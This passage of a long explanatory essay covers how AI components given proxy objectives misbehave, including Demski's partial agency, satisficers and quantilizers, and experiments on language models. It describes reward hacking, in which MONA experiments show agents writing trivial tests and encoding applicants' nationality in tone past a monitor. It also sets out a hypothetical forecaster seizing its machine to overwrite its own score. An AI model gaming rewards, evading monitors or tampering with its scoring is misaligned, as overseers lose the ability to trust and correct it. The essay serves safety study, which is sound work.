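| Random linear problems | 0.136 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 180 s | 6 s |
| Knapsack | 0.103 | 0.082 | 0.086 | 303 s | 10 s |
| Shortest path | 0.144 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 19 s | 13 s |

SPO+ cut regret by almost 90% on the random problems but by only about 20% on the house prices. Training for accuracy took less than a tenth of a second in every case, so a designer with limited computing time might do better to use it on a more flexible model.

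Forecasts are also harder to reuse when the forecaster was trained on one set of decisions. Suppose the 10-minute road closes and the only alternative to the 11-minute road is a ring road that takes 15 minutes. A forecast of 20 minutes for the 11-minute road now sends the van round the ring road and wastes 4 minutes, while a forecast of 11.5 sends it down the faster road. Hu and colleagues consider it a major advantage of accurate forecasts that people can use them to work out what would happen under different constraints. Like other narrow objectives, doing well on one set of decisions can become the wrong objective when the rest of the system changes.

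### Training on both at once

Designers can also combine the two aims. In *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025) found that adding the loss for accuracy to the loss for the system's goal can work badly. At each step of training, each loss gives a direction in which to change the model. In one of their problems, the two directions usually conflicted, and the push towards accuracy was typically 10 to 1,000 times as strong, so it largely determined how the model changed.

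Their method moves the model halfway between the two directions. The table shows regret on a scale from 0, the best possible, to 1. In the advertising problem, the system chooses websites so that as many users as possible click on at least one advertisement. The harder version adds 500 random click rates for the forecaster to predict.

| Problem | Accuracy only | Decisions only | Losses added equally | Directions weighted equally |
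|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, equal weights | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| Knapsack, varied weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Advertising | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.380 | 0.102 |
| Advertising, 500 random rates added | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.533 | 0.278 |
| Share portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.504 |

The combined method beat both pure ones on all five problems, although the results varied a lot between runs and the differences for the portfolio problem are too small to mean much. Combining the two probably helps because accuracy provides a gradient where regret is flat. A version that gradually phased out training for accuracy, as Kimi Team did with its bonuses for delegation, performed about as well.

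Rodriguez-Diaz, Bansak and Paulson (2025), in *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, use shadow prices to bring the system's goal into training. One test assigns 50 people to three places with limited capacity. For each person, the method subtracts each place's shadow price from the forecast benefit of sending them there, and favours the place with the highest result. Training can then consider one person at a time, and the system solves the full assignment problem only occasionally, to update the prices. The plain version tended to inflate the forecasts for the most valuable options, so Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues adjusted the loss. They also added a squared-error term to make training more stable. Their method reached low regret much sooner than the competing methods. On the larger problems, one of those methods eventually did slightly better, but took roughly 100 times as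 long.

### Accurate about what?

A forecast can be accurate but predict the wrong quantity for the decision it informs. Suppose a baker pays 2 for each loaf and loses 10 whenever a customer finds none left, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 loaves. The correct forecast of average demand is 50, but ordering 50 loaves has an expected cost of 225, compared with 180 for ordering 80. Liu gives the general rule, which is to order enough to meet demand with probability (p − c)/p, where c is the cost of a loaf and p is the cost of a lost sale. In this example, that probability is 80%.

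The forecaster doesn't need to aim at the baker's profits to be useful here. It could report the level that demand will stay below 80% of the time, or the probability of each level of demand, and be just as truthful. Liu notes that for some problems with several products, no single number per product is enough, so the planner needs the whole distribution.

The system's goal can also determine which data to collect. In another of Liu's examples, one road has a fixed cost and the cost of the other depends on a feature, such as the weather, that ranges from 0 to 8. The best choice changes when the feature is about 1, but a straight line fitted for accuracy puts the change at 4. Liu recommends collecting data mostly where the feature is between 0 and 2. Observations above 4 would improve the forecasts without improving any decision. More generally, a system can stop gathering data about a case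 once all the costs that are still plausible lead to the same decision.

A similar problem arises in *model-based control*, where a learned model predicts what each action will do and a planner uses those predictions to choose actions. Researchers call the gap between what the model is trained for and what the planner needs *objective mismatch*.

Suppose a warehouse robot learns its stopping distance from 990 stops on dry floors and 10 on wet ones. Model A underestimates the distance by 1 cm on dry floors and 50 cm on wet ones, for an average squared error of about 26 cm². Model B underestimates it by 6 cm on both, for an average of 36 cm². Model A is more accurate on average, but if the robot leaves a 20 cm margin, it will hit the shelves whenever the floor is wet with model A, and never with model B. A planner can make this worse by searching for the plan with the best predicted result,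 since that favours plans whose results the model overestimates.

The designers could train the model on how well the robot does its job, or they could record more stops on wet floors and give errors on those stops more weight. With the second option, the model would still aim at the truth, and the robot's job would determine where accuracy matters most. The second option seems the better first step, since the same model may have to work with a new planner next year.

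### What a forecaster might do for a good outcome

In the experiments on decision-focused learning, training compares forecasts with recorded costs, so a forecast of 5 minutes can't change how long yesterday's trip took. A forecaster is more able to influence its own score if its reward is the outcome itself, or somebody's opinion of it.

Suppose a firm rewards its forecaster for punctual deliveries. The forecaster can raise its reward by predicting 40 minutes for a 30-minute trip, so that the driver leaves early. Punctuality improves, but the program that notifies customers now gives them the wrong time. The driver may also notice the spare ten minutes and start leaving later, so the forecaster then has to predict 50. Because the forecast is now chosen to influence when the driver leaves, other components can't rely on it as evidence of how long the trip will take.

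A forecaster rewarded for how pleased a manager is with the forecast does best by predicting whatever the manager hopes for. The acting part in MIRI's two-part agent had a similar incentive to make the other part overestimate the bank balance. The planner then works from false information, and its own calculations won't reveal the problem.

A forecaster that shared the firm's goal would try to mislead the driver only when doing so helped the firm. To know when it helped, the forecaster would have to predict how the driver, the customers and every other user of the forecast would react. It would then be doing the planner's job as well as its own, which defeats the purpose of dividing the work.

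### Changing the map but not the territory

Rewarding accuracy has its own danger, because a forecaster can also make its forecasts accurate by changing the world. In *Partial Agency*, Demski (2019) asks why this happens so rarely. When people find that their beliefs don't match reality, they normally change their beliefs, though changing reality would remove the mismatch just as well.

Demski calls this *partial agency*, which means optimising through some channels of influence while ignoring others. Let θ be a forecaster's settings and L(θ, θ) its total error. The first θ affects the error through the quality of each answer, and the second through the effect of those answers on later questions. Ordinary training improves the first θ while treating the second as fixed.

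Demski's explanation is that learning is mostly *episodic*, meaning that it consists of many separate attempts with feedback on each. Suppose a neural network could lose 1 point by answering one question slightly worse, but gain 10 because this makes the next question easier. If training scores each answer separately, it penalises whatever part of the network produced the worse answer. The 10 points reinforce whatever part answered the easier question well, which may be a different one. Over time, the parts that produce the manipulation lose influence to the parts that benefit from it. Reinforcement learning, however, can credit an action with its later effects, so it could reinforce the manipulation for its net gain of 9.

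The forecaster trained on separate answers is less accurate than it could be, and Demski thinks this is what we want. Demski also suggests that even an agent that pursues its goal through every available channel needs some part that works this way, because it can't plan well if its beliefs change to suit the plan.

Demski called these "very rough intuitions". One commenter thought the effect came from treating each example as an independent sample, so that the algorithm cannot represent one answer influencing the next question. Demski replied that the argument also works for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that does not assume independent samples. If one hypothesis uses its weight to make the data predictable, at some loss to itself, a rival can predict the same data without that loss and gain weight until the manipulation stops working. The same commenter doubted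 that such incentives would restrain a powerful system, because a model that could reason about its situation and had long-term goals might use the ignored channels anyway.

A year later, in the comments on *nostalgebraist* (Kaj_Sotala, 2020), Demski questioned whether forming beliefs is optimisation at all. Bayes' rule updates a belief in proportion to the evidence. If a traffic jam and a clear road are equally likely, and a radio report is three times as likely when there is a jam, the odds become three to one. The rule doesn't search for the belief with the best score, so it can't find that changing the traffic would score better. But real forecasters usually only approximate this rule, and their designers often find the approximation by searching for a model with low error.

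### Could a forecaster tamper with its own score?

Wei Dai objected that a forecaster that looks at one question at a time could still change the world, for example by influencing how the system scores its current answer. Dai imagined that training produces a learned optimiser whose objective is to keep a low number in the part of the computer's memory that stores its error. It would answer a wide range of questions well, because good answers keep that number low. But once it understood the computer well enough, it might output text that exploited a software flaw, took over the machine and overwrote the number or the correct answer.

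One reply was that training is unlikely to produce an objective about a memory location, because that requires a detailed model of the computer. Similarly, an animal would need to know a lot of biology to care about spreading its DNA. Animals avoid pain instead, which is much simpler. Dai answered that a forecaster with the simpler objective wouldn't score quite as well on varied data, so enough further training might favour one whose objective is about the memory location.

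Another commenter described a less direct route. A forecaster might start with the objective of answering accurately and later learn that a certain memory location always holds the accurate answer. Its objective could therefore shift to reporting whatever that location holds, perhaps even after training had ended.

Demski accepted Dai's point and concluded that ignoring effects on later questions is a weaker condition than making beliefs match the world. Nobody in the discussion offered an experiment. Dai's scenario requires a forecaster that is an optimiser and knows about the machine it runs on, so it is unlikely to arise with a linear model of travel times. It is harder to dismiss for a very capable general model, and keeping the stored answers out of that model's reach would be a sensible precaution.

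### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster can change the outcome it predicts without tampering with anything, if people act on its forecasts. When enough drivers follow an app that predicts one road will be faster, that road slows down. The recommendations in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation also changed users' tastes.

A forecast can also make the outcome it predicts more likely. Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will fail, and depositors who see a high number withdraw their money, so the actual chance of failure is 0.1 + 0.8p. The forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives.

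| Published forecast | Actual chance of failure | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

Only the forecast of 50% is correct, but it has the highest average penalty. A forecaster that accounted for its own influence would publish 0% or 100%. It would have no preference between them, although one makes the bank much more likely to survive.

Demski's argument implies a different result if training scores each forecast against what happened and ignores the forecast's influence on the outcome. While the published forecast is 0%, a rival forecast of 10% has an average penalty of 0.09 and beats it. Publishing that forecast raises the chance of failure to 18%, and a forecast of 18% then does better still. The process continues until the forecast reaches 50%, where no rival can improve on it. Garrabrant suggests asking for beliefs that are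 more accurate than any slightly altered version, which leads to the same forecast provided that the comparison holds the world fixed.

How designers select a forecaster therefore matters. If they run each candidate in its own copy of a simulated world and keep the one with the lowest total penalty, they will select for influence over outcomes, and the winner will publish 0% or 100%. Demski accepted that simulations allow this kind of optimisation from outside.

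But truthfulness isn't enough to protect the bank. The correct forecast leaves it with a 50% chance of failing, compared with 10% if the forecaster had falsely said there was no risk. There can also be more than one correct forecast. If the chance of failure is 5% whenever the published forecast is below one half, and 95% otherwise, then 5% and 95% are both correct and equally accurate. Training for accuracy could settle on either, depending on where it started.

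It would be safer to ask the forecaster a question whose answer doesn't depend on what it publishes, such as how likely the bank is to fail if nobody sees a forecast. The forecaster could also report how the chance of failure would change with each possible announcement, without announcing anything. A separate component that takes the system's goal into account could then decide whether to publish a forecast, reassure depositors with facts, or lend the bank money.

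## Does it help if components stop at "good enough"?

The forecaster that published 0% or 100% was minimizing its penalty. If it had settled for any penalty up to 0.25, it could have published the correct forecast of 50%, but every other forecast would have met that standard too. Similarly, a component that only has to be "good enough" often no longer has a reason to go to extremes, but its objective doesn't determine what it will do instead.

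### Simon's stopping rule

Economists traditionally assumed that a rational person can rank every possible outcome and work out which option leads to the best one. Simon saw no evidence that people do this in complicated situations, and in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) he described a simpler method they could manage. The person looks at options one at a time and takes the first whose outcome meets an *aspiration level*, the threshold for a satisfactory outcome. A year later, Simon called this *satisficing* and argued that animals and people adapt well enough to satisfice but don't generally optimise.

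Simon's example is a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. An obvious objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, though both are satisfactory. One of Simon's answers was that offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options prove easy to find and falls when they prove hard to find, so the search is likely to end eventually. A more persistent searcher keeps the level where it is and looks for options outside the original list.

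A seller who knew the probabilities of all the later offers could calculate what price to hold out for. Simon shows that the best price on any day is the amount the seller can expect by refusing and carrying on. Suppose one offer comes on each of three days, each is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller has to take the last one. The last offer is worth $15,000 on average, so the seller should hold out for that on the second day. Doing so brings in $16,250 on average, so the seller should hold out for that on the first day. Simon thought a real seller would instead start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust it.

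Satisficing can save a lot of work. Sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> variations. Simon tested two positions, in which he looked for any move that led to a clearly won position, not necessarily the best one, and had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

The method also works without a common scale of value. If an option has several kinds of payoff V<sub>1</sub>, V<sub>2</sub> and so on, each gets its own standard k<sub>i</sub>, and the option is satisfactory when

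V<sub>i</sub> ≥ k<sub>i</sub> for every i.

Someone choosing a job can set standards for salary, climate and prestige without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. Similarly, a firm could ask its delivery department to deliver within 48 hours, damage at most 1% of parts and spend no more than $110,000. Nobody has to work out how many hours of delay are as bad as one broken part.

The drawback of this convenience is that the departments have no reason to improve on a plan that meets every standard. When departments A and B shared 6 units of machine time, an equal split gave A a gain of 27 and B a gain of 15. If those gains were their standards, both departments would be satisfied and G would stay at 42, although a price of 4 would have raised it to 44.

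### What a standard leaves open

Simon noticed that satisficing can make choices hard to predict. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another, so the choice depends on which one the player happens to find first. This doesn't matter in chess, because every checkmate wins, but it does for a component whose standard leaves out something that matters to the overall goal.

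A scheduling program that has to get at least 95% of deliveries to customers on time could meet that standard by asking for another van or by refusing all orders from remote villages. A human manager would probably think of the van first, but a program might search in a different order.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises another objection, that a satisficer might build a maximiser, since maximising can be a very effective way to satisfice. The scheduling program might pass the job to another program that maximises the share of deliveries on time. This would take little effort and easily meet the standard, but the second program would raise that share by dropping the villages.

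A stricter standard can make both problems worse. When few options pass, those that do are more likely to be unusual, and if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, they may have passed because of a huge error. Requiring near certainty has a similar effect, because a component that must be 99.9999% sure of meeting even a modest target has a reason to control anything that might interfere.

The firm could add a ceiling and ask for between 95% and 97% of deliveries to be on time. The program would then have no reason to maximise the on-time rate, but it could still reach 96% by refusing to deliver to some of the villages. The standard has to cover everything the firm cares about, or something else has to limit the program to ordinary ways of meeting it.

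### Choosing at random from the better options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the second of these remedies in 2015. A *quantilizer* takes options from a trusted source, such as the plans that experienced dispatchers would produce, ranks them by a proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule. Let D(a) be the probability that the source produces option a. The quantilizer takes options in order of proxy score, highest first, until their combined probability reaches q. It chooses each of these options with probability D(a)/q, except the last, which gets only the remaining probability, and it never chooses any other option.

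If dispatchers produce 100 plans equally often, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks one of the ten best-scoring plans, each with a probability of 10% instead of 1%. With q = 1, it imitates the dispatchers. As q approaches zero, it always picks the best-scoring plan they produce.

The safety guarantee follows from the fact that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the source. Let h(a) be the harm that option a does, which can't be negative. Then the quantilizer's expected harm is

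Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q]h(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a)h(a),

where Q(a) is its probability of choosing a. The last sum is the source's own expected harm. If a dispatcher's plan causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most one time in ten thousand.

This is a worst case, in which all the harmful plans are among the top 1%. If harm is unrelated to the proxy score, the risk stays at one in a million. The designer doesn't have to know which case applies, or even what the harmful plans look like.

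The guarantee is stronger than one based only on the average amount of change. In the earlier example from Kwa and colleagues, a model could make rewards above 1,000 ten million times as likely while its KL divergence from the original rose by only 0.15 nats. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can have a divergence of up to 2.3 nats, but it can't make anything more than ten times as likely. Carey criticises, on related grounds, methods that choose the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and similarity to human behaviour. These methods may choose an action that people almost never take, in which case the possible loss is unlimited.

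Quantilizing also addresses the objection about building a maximiser. If dispatchers almost never hand their whole job to an unrestricted optimiser, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, however well that plan scores. But this protection weakens as q gets smaller, and a quantilizer needs a small q to be useful for hard tasks. To have a good chance of finding a plan that dispatchers would produce once in a billion attempts, it would need a q of about one in a billion, and the guarantee would then be worthless.

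An intermediate q is often sensible. Suppose the proxy score averages 10 for the source's plans, 14 for the top 10% and 15 for the top 1%, and the harm that the proxy misses averages 0.1 under the source. The guaranteed result is the average score minus 0.1/q, which is 9.9 for imitation, 13 for q = 0.1 and 5 for q = 0.01. The stricter quantilizer scores slightly better but could do far more harm. Taylor proved that when hidden effects can only be harmful, no other strategy offers a better guarantee than a quantilizer with the right q.

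Carey drops that condition and shows that if an option's hidden effects could also be good, by up to 1 point, the possible hidden loss at q = 0.1 rises from 1 point to 10. The source's average may look harmless only because good effects in most plans offset terrible effects in the rest, and the quantilizer may pick from the rest. When hidden benefits have no limit, imitating the source is the only strategy with any guarantee. So the baseline has to count harms separately, without subtracting the benefits that people's choices usually bring.

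The source can also be a problem. An accurate prediction of what one dispatcher will do on a given day may put nearly all its probability on a single plan, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A vaguer prediction offers more plans, but some may come from the predictor's mistakes rather than from anything a dispatcher would do.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks by training programs to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human attempts:

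- In *Mountain Car*, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded being further to the right.
- In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward.
- In *Video Pinball*, the proxy was the game's score, which a player could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward penalised this trick.

Programs that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than these maximisers every time. On Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

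That result is disappointing for Video Pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee assumes that the quantilizer samples exactly from the right options, but these programs had to learn from examples. There were only 380 pinball games, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 had about 38 to imitate. Learning from so few may have cancelled out the benefit of choosing good games.

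### Combining cautious components

The guarantee for one quantilizer may not protect a system that contains many. Suppose ten components each choose from ten equally likely options, and a disaster happens only if every component picks its top-scoring option. If they all choose at random, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If they are quantilizers with q = 0.1, each always picks its top option, so the disaster is certain.

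If the trusted sources are independent, the probability of any combination of choices is the product of the separate probabilities. Each quantilizer can multiply the probability of its own choice by up to 1/q, so n of them can multiply the probability of a combination by at most (1/q)<sup>n</sup>, which is the general bound. With ten components and q = 0.1, that factor is ten billion, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for a baseline risk of one in a million.

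This worst case occurs only if the harm depends on a particular choice by every component and all of those choices score well. Many harms aren't like that. If any one of the ten components could cause a disaster alone, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so under its trusted source, the total risk is about one in 100,000. Quantilizing raises that risk at most tenfold, to one in 10,000. If the harm depends on two particular components, quantilizing multiplies the risk by at most 100.

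To limit the joint factor to ten, a designer could give each component a q of about 0.79, since 0.79<sup>10</sup> is roughly 0.1. But a component that rejects only the worst 21% of its options doesn't optimise much. The alternative is a single quantilizer with q = 0.1 that picks complete plans for all ten components. It keeps the simple guarantee, but somebody has to supply trusted plans for the whole system and rank them, which is the work dividing the system was meant to avoid.

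Treating components as independent can also cause errors before any quantilizing begins. Two engineering teams might always agree on whether to use metric or imperial screws, and choose each half the time. If a designer models each team separately, each model will produce metric plans half the time. Choosing independently from the two models then gives mismatched screws half the time, although the real teams never make that mistake. The bound of (1/q)<sup>n</sup> still holds, but relative to this independent baseline, which nobody had reason to trust.

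The same multiplication applies when one component makes ten decisions in a row, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A planner can instead limit how much more likely each situation becomes over the whole sequence, but it then has to plan all the decisions together.

A system can also fall short of a standard that each of its parts meets. If five parts each succeed 95% of the time, all five have to work, and their failures are independent, the system succeeds only 0.95<sup>5</sup> of the time, or about 77%. If all the parts failed on the same occasions, the system would succeed 95% of the time, and if no two ever failed together, 75%.

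If a system needs all five of its independent parts to work, each part must succeed about 99% of the time for the system to succeed 95% of the time. The right standard for a part depends on how many other parts there are and how they are connected, so it has to be set by someone who can see the whole system, not just that part's work. If a second part could take over whenever the first one failed, 95% for each would be more than enough, since both would fail only once in 400 times.

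### Passing a target down from step to step

A planner can work out these local standards as it goes. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent that aims to bring the expected total of some quantity into an acceptable range. At each step, it turns the target for the whole task into a target for the rest of it.

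The method is easiest to follow with one quantity and an exact target. For each action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals that could follow, Q<sub>min</sub> and Q<sub>max</sub>. It also calculates the lowest and highest totals still to come from each possible next state, V<sub>min</sub> and V<sub>max</sub>. If the target E lies a fraction

λ = (E − Q<sub>min</sub>)/(Q<sub>max</sub> − Q<sub>min</sub>)

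of the way up the action's range, then the new target is the same fraction of the way up the next state's range, V<sub>min</sub> + λ(V<sub>max</sub> − V<sub>min</sub>).

For example, suppose a purchasing component has to buy an expected total of 100 tonnes of steel over two weeks, and it orders 65 tonnes in the first week. In the second week, the market is equally likely to be tight, with up to 40 tonnes available, or loose, with up to 100. The component can buy at most 70 tonnes on average that week, so the expected total can be anywhere from 65 to 135. The target of 100 is halfway up that range, so the component aims for half the maximum in each market, which is 20 tonnes if the market is tight and 50 if it is loose. These average 35 tonnes and bring the expected total to 100.

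No step in this plan involves buying as much as possible. A component told to buy "at least 100 tonnes" could have bought everything for sale and still met its standard.

Sometimes the action that seems best for other reasons can't reach the target. Suppose the component could order only 20 or 120 tonnes in the first week. The small order would allow an expected total of 20 to 90 tonnes, and the large one 120 to 190. Choosing the small order two-thirds of the time and aiming for 90, and otherwise choosing the large one and aiming for 120, gives an average of 100. But after the small order, 90 is the highest total the component can expect. Aiming for the highest possible total makes it a maximiser again, so it has to buy all the steel it can find in the second week.

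Dima and colleagues' full method uses ranges instead of exact targets and can handle several quantities at once. One example is a request to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The acceptable combinations form a set, which the agent shifts and shrinks at each step to keep it within what is possible. Like Simon's separate standards, this doesn't require combining the quantities into a single score. An agent that starts with only a minimum is a satisficer at first, but as the set shrinks, its later targets may exclude the maximum.

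The agent can use its remaining freedom to be careful, by preferring actions that are close to a trusted default or that keep the total from varying much. Dima and colleagues also suggest avoiding states with a high *disordering potential*, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make later events if it malfunctioned or tried to. If the agent has one move left and the result of each action is certain, this is the natural logarithm of the number of states it could reach, about 0.7 for two states and 2.1 for eight. They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, and suggest choosing at random in a way that favours lower values.

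Components that stop at "good enough" are quite well suited to dividing up work. Dima and colleagues point out that even if the overall goal is to maximise something, the top level of a large system can choose subtasks and pass them down as targets. A purchasing component then needs only the amount of steel to buy, not its purpose. However, the top level can still cause trouble by searching for the set of targets that scores best on a flawed proxy.

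The guarantee also depends on the agent having an accurate model of its surroundings, with a finite number of states, none of which it can return to. Early experiments suggest that an agent could learn the necessary ranges instead, at least for a single quantity. To find those ranges, it has to work out what a maximiser and a minimiser would do, so it needs much of a maximiser's knowledge even though it rarely acts like one.

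An expected total can also hide extreme results. A 1% chance of buying 10,000 tonnes of steel and a 99% chance of buying none give an expected total of 100 tonnes. Meeting the target on average may not be what the rest of the system needs, which is why Dima and colleagues' suggestion about reducing variation matters.

### When too much is as bad as too little

Many quantities have a right level to maintain. A body needs a certain temperature, and a warehouse needs enough stock but not so much that it blocks the aisles. A *set-point objective* penalises a component when a quantity x is above or below its target x*, for instance by the squared distance (x − x*)². Biologists call maintaining such levels *homeostasis*.

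A component with a set-point, such as 100 units of a resource, has no reason to accumulate more than that. But it may still put great effort into hitting the target exactly or protecting it from disturbance, because minimising the distance to a target is a kind of maximising. Accepting any level within a band, such as 95 to 105, removes the reason to hit the target exactly, though the component may still act to stop anything from pushing the level out of the band.

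Set-points also encourage a component to attend to several quantities at once, because two small errors are penalized less than one large one. If two levels are each 5 away from their targets, the squared penalty is 50, but if one is exactly right and the other is 10 away, it is 100. Diminishing returns have the same effect for quantities with no upper target. If the gains from a and b units are √a and √b, splitting 10 units equally gives a total of about 4.5, while putting them all into one gives about 3.2. If the gains were a and b, every split would give 10, so the component could neglect one quantity completely without lowering the total.

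Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep to objectives like these. They ran each test ten times on each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model read the current levels and its latest reward, then replied with the amounts to consume or collect. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that the tests were meant to find out whether the runaway behaviour known from reinforcement learning also affects language models.

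Both models were generally good at keeping a single level near its target despite random disturbances. They had much more trouble with two levels, even though the levels were independent. In one run with GPT-4o mini, the second level was already 287 above its target by step 28. The model's requests then rose in increments of 5, with a few interruptions, from 15 units to 325 at step 99. The second level ended the run 10,978 above its target, while the first was only 3 away.

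In another test, the models could collect up to 10 units per step, divided between two goods with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split its units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it collected only the first good, finishing with 1,076 units of that and 154 of the other. An explicit hint about balancing improved results considerably but didn't always work. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini started with an equal split, switched entirely to the second good at step 6, and finished with 125 units of the first and 1,105 of the second.

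Pihlakas and Kuriakose report examples of failure but no overall failure rate, and some runs went well to the end. In one of the two-level runs, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then let one of them rise until it was over 200 too high. A designer who tested this component for only 20 steps would have missed the failure.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose think language models may have an underlying bias towards maximising one thing without limit. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the models start to imitate their own recent replies. Imitation seems to fit the most dramatic run better. Requests that rise by five each time look like the continuation of a number series, whereas a component maximising without limit could have asked for a million at once. The rewards shown to the model also got worse as the level rose, so it wasn't maximising its reward.

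Much more capable models have since replaced both of these and may do better. But whichever explanation is right, describing a bounded objective to a language model didn't reliably make it pursue one. Here, a few lines of ordinary code would have stopped the runaway consumption, whether or not the model understood why, by working like a feedback controller and rejecting any amount that would take a level past its target.

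## Does it help to limit a component's time, actions or foresight?

A controller that rejects excessive requests works regardless of the component's objective. Designers can impose similar limits by stopping a component after a set time, restricting what it can see or affect, or rewarding it only for what happens soon.

### Deadlines and fences

A deadline stops small errors from building up. In the two-level tests, GPT-4o mini sometimes behaved well for dozens of steps before its requests grew out of control. If it was imitating its own recent replies, starting a new conversation every 20 steps would probably have helped. Vaid's experiments on copied cheating also suggest that fresh starts help, because an accepted cheat had much less effect on the next problem when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

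The drawback of a deadline is that somebody has to split any job that outlasts it, and each new component has only the information the last one wrote down. A deadline also doesn't prevent harm that takes only a second, such as deleting a file.

Restricting a component's actions deals with that kind of harm. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a program that manages a data centre's workload and can take any action within a safe range. But the designer has to know which actions are dangerous, and outside simple settings there are usually many ways to reach the same result. Tight restrictions also rule out good options, and, like a narrow output channel, they don't make the component rank the remaining options correctly.

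Designers can also restrict the information a component receives. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler points out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however cleverly it encodes its messages. This protection doesn't require anyone to understand how the component works, but the component may do its job worse without the missing information.

### Rewarding one step at a time

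Limits on foresight address a different failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn to do something now that makes a later reward easier to get. If the rewards are slightly wrong, it may learn a plan that exploits the error even though each step looks innocent. Farquhar and colleagues call this *multi-step reward hacking* when the plan needs at least two steps to work.

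Their remedy is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", or MONA. In state s, ordinary training favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[all later rewards],

while MONA favours the one that maximises

r<sup>I</sup>(s, a) + r<sup>A</sup>(s, a).

Here r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward, and r<sup>A</sup> is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what the action led to. The training program records a whole run, splits it into single steps, adds r<sup>A</sup> to each step's immediate reward, and updates the model as if every step were a complete task.

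In one experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered, and the program's score was the share of the tests it passed. The rating counted for a tenth as much as the program's score. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both get the top rating, worth 0.1, and the model's programs pass 60% of thorough tests and all the trivial ones. Ordinary training then gives a total reward of 1.1 for trivial tests and 0.7 for thorough ones. Under MONA, writing the tests earns only the rating, which is 0.1 either way, so the reward doesn't favor trivial tests.

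The results matched this reasoning. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was given a problem about sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward but did worse on good tests that the agents hadn't written. Both kinds of agent tried the trick during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it. The setup was somewhat artificial, because the researchers wanted to leave the model room to improve and so had told it that it was a "bad programmer".

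### A code hidden in the tone

The second test used invented loan applications. The agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality pointed to it every time. The rewarded decision earned 1 and the other earned −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

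The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, its summary was reassuring if the applicant was Welsh and doubtful if the same applicant was English. When the researchers switched only the nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

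The monitor may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. Drexler's kind of limit would have been a surer fix, since a summariser that never saw the nationality couldn't have leaked it. But that works only when the designer knows in advance which fact to remove.

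The third test, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Each box earned 1 point, so an agent could score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that DeepMind released. The ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent did the intended task 99.9% of the time and never hacked the reward.

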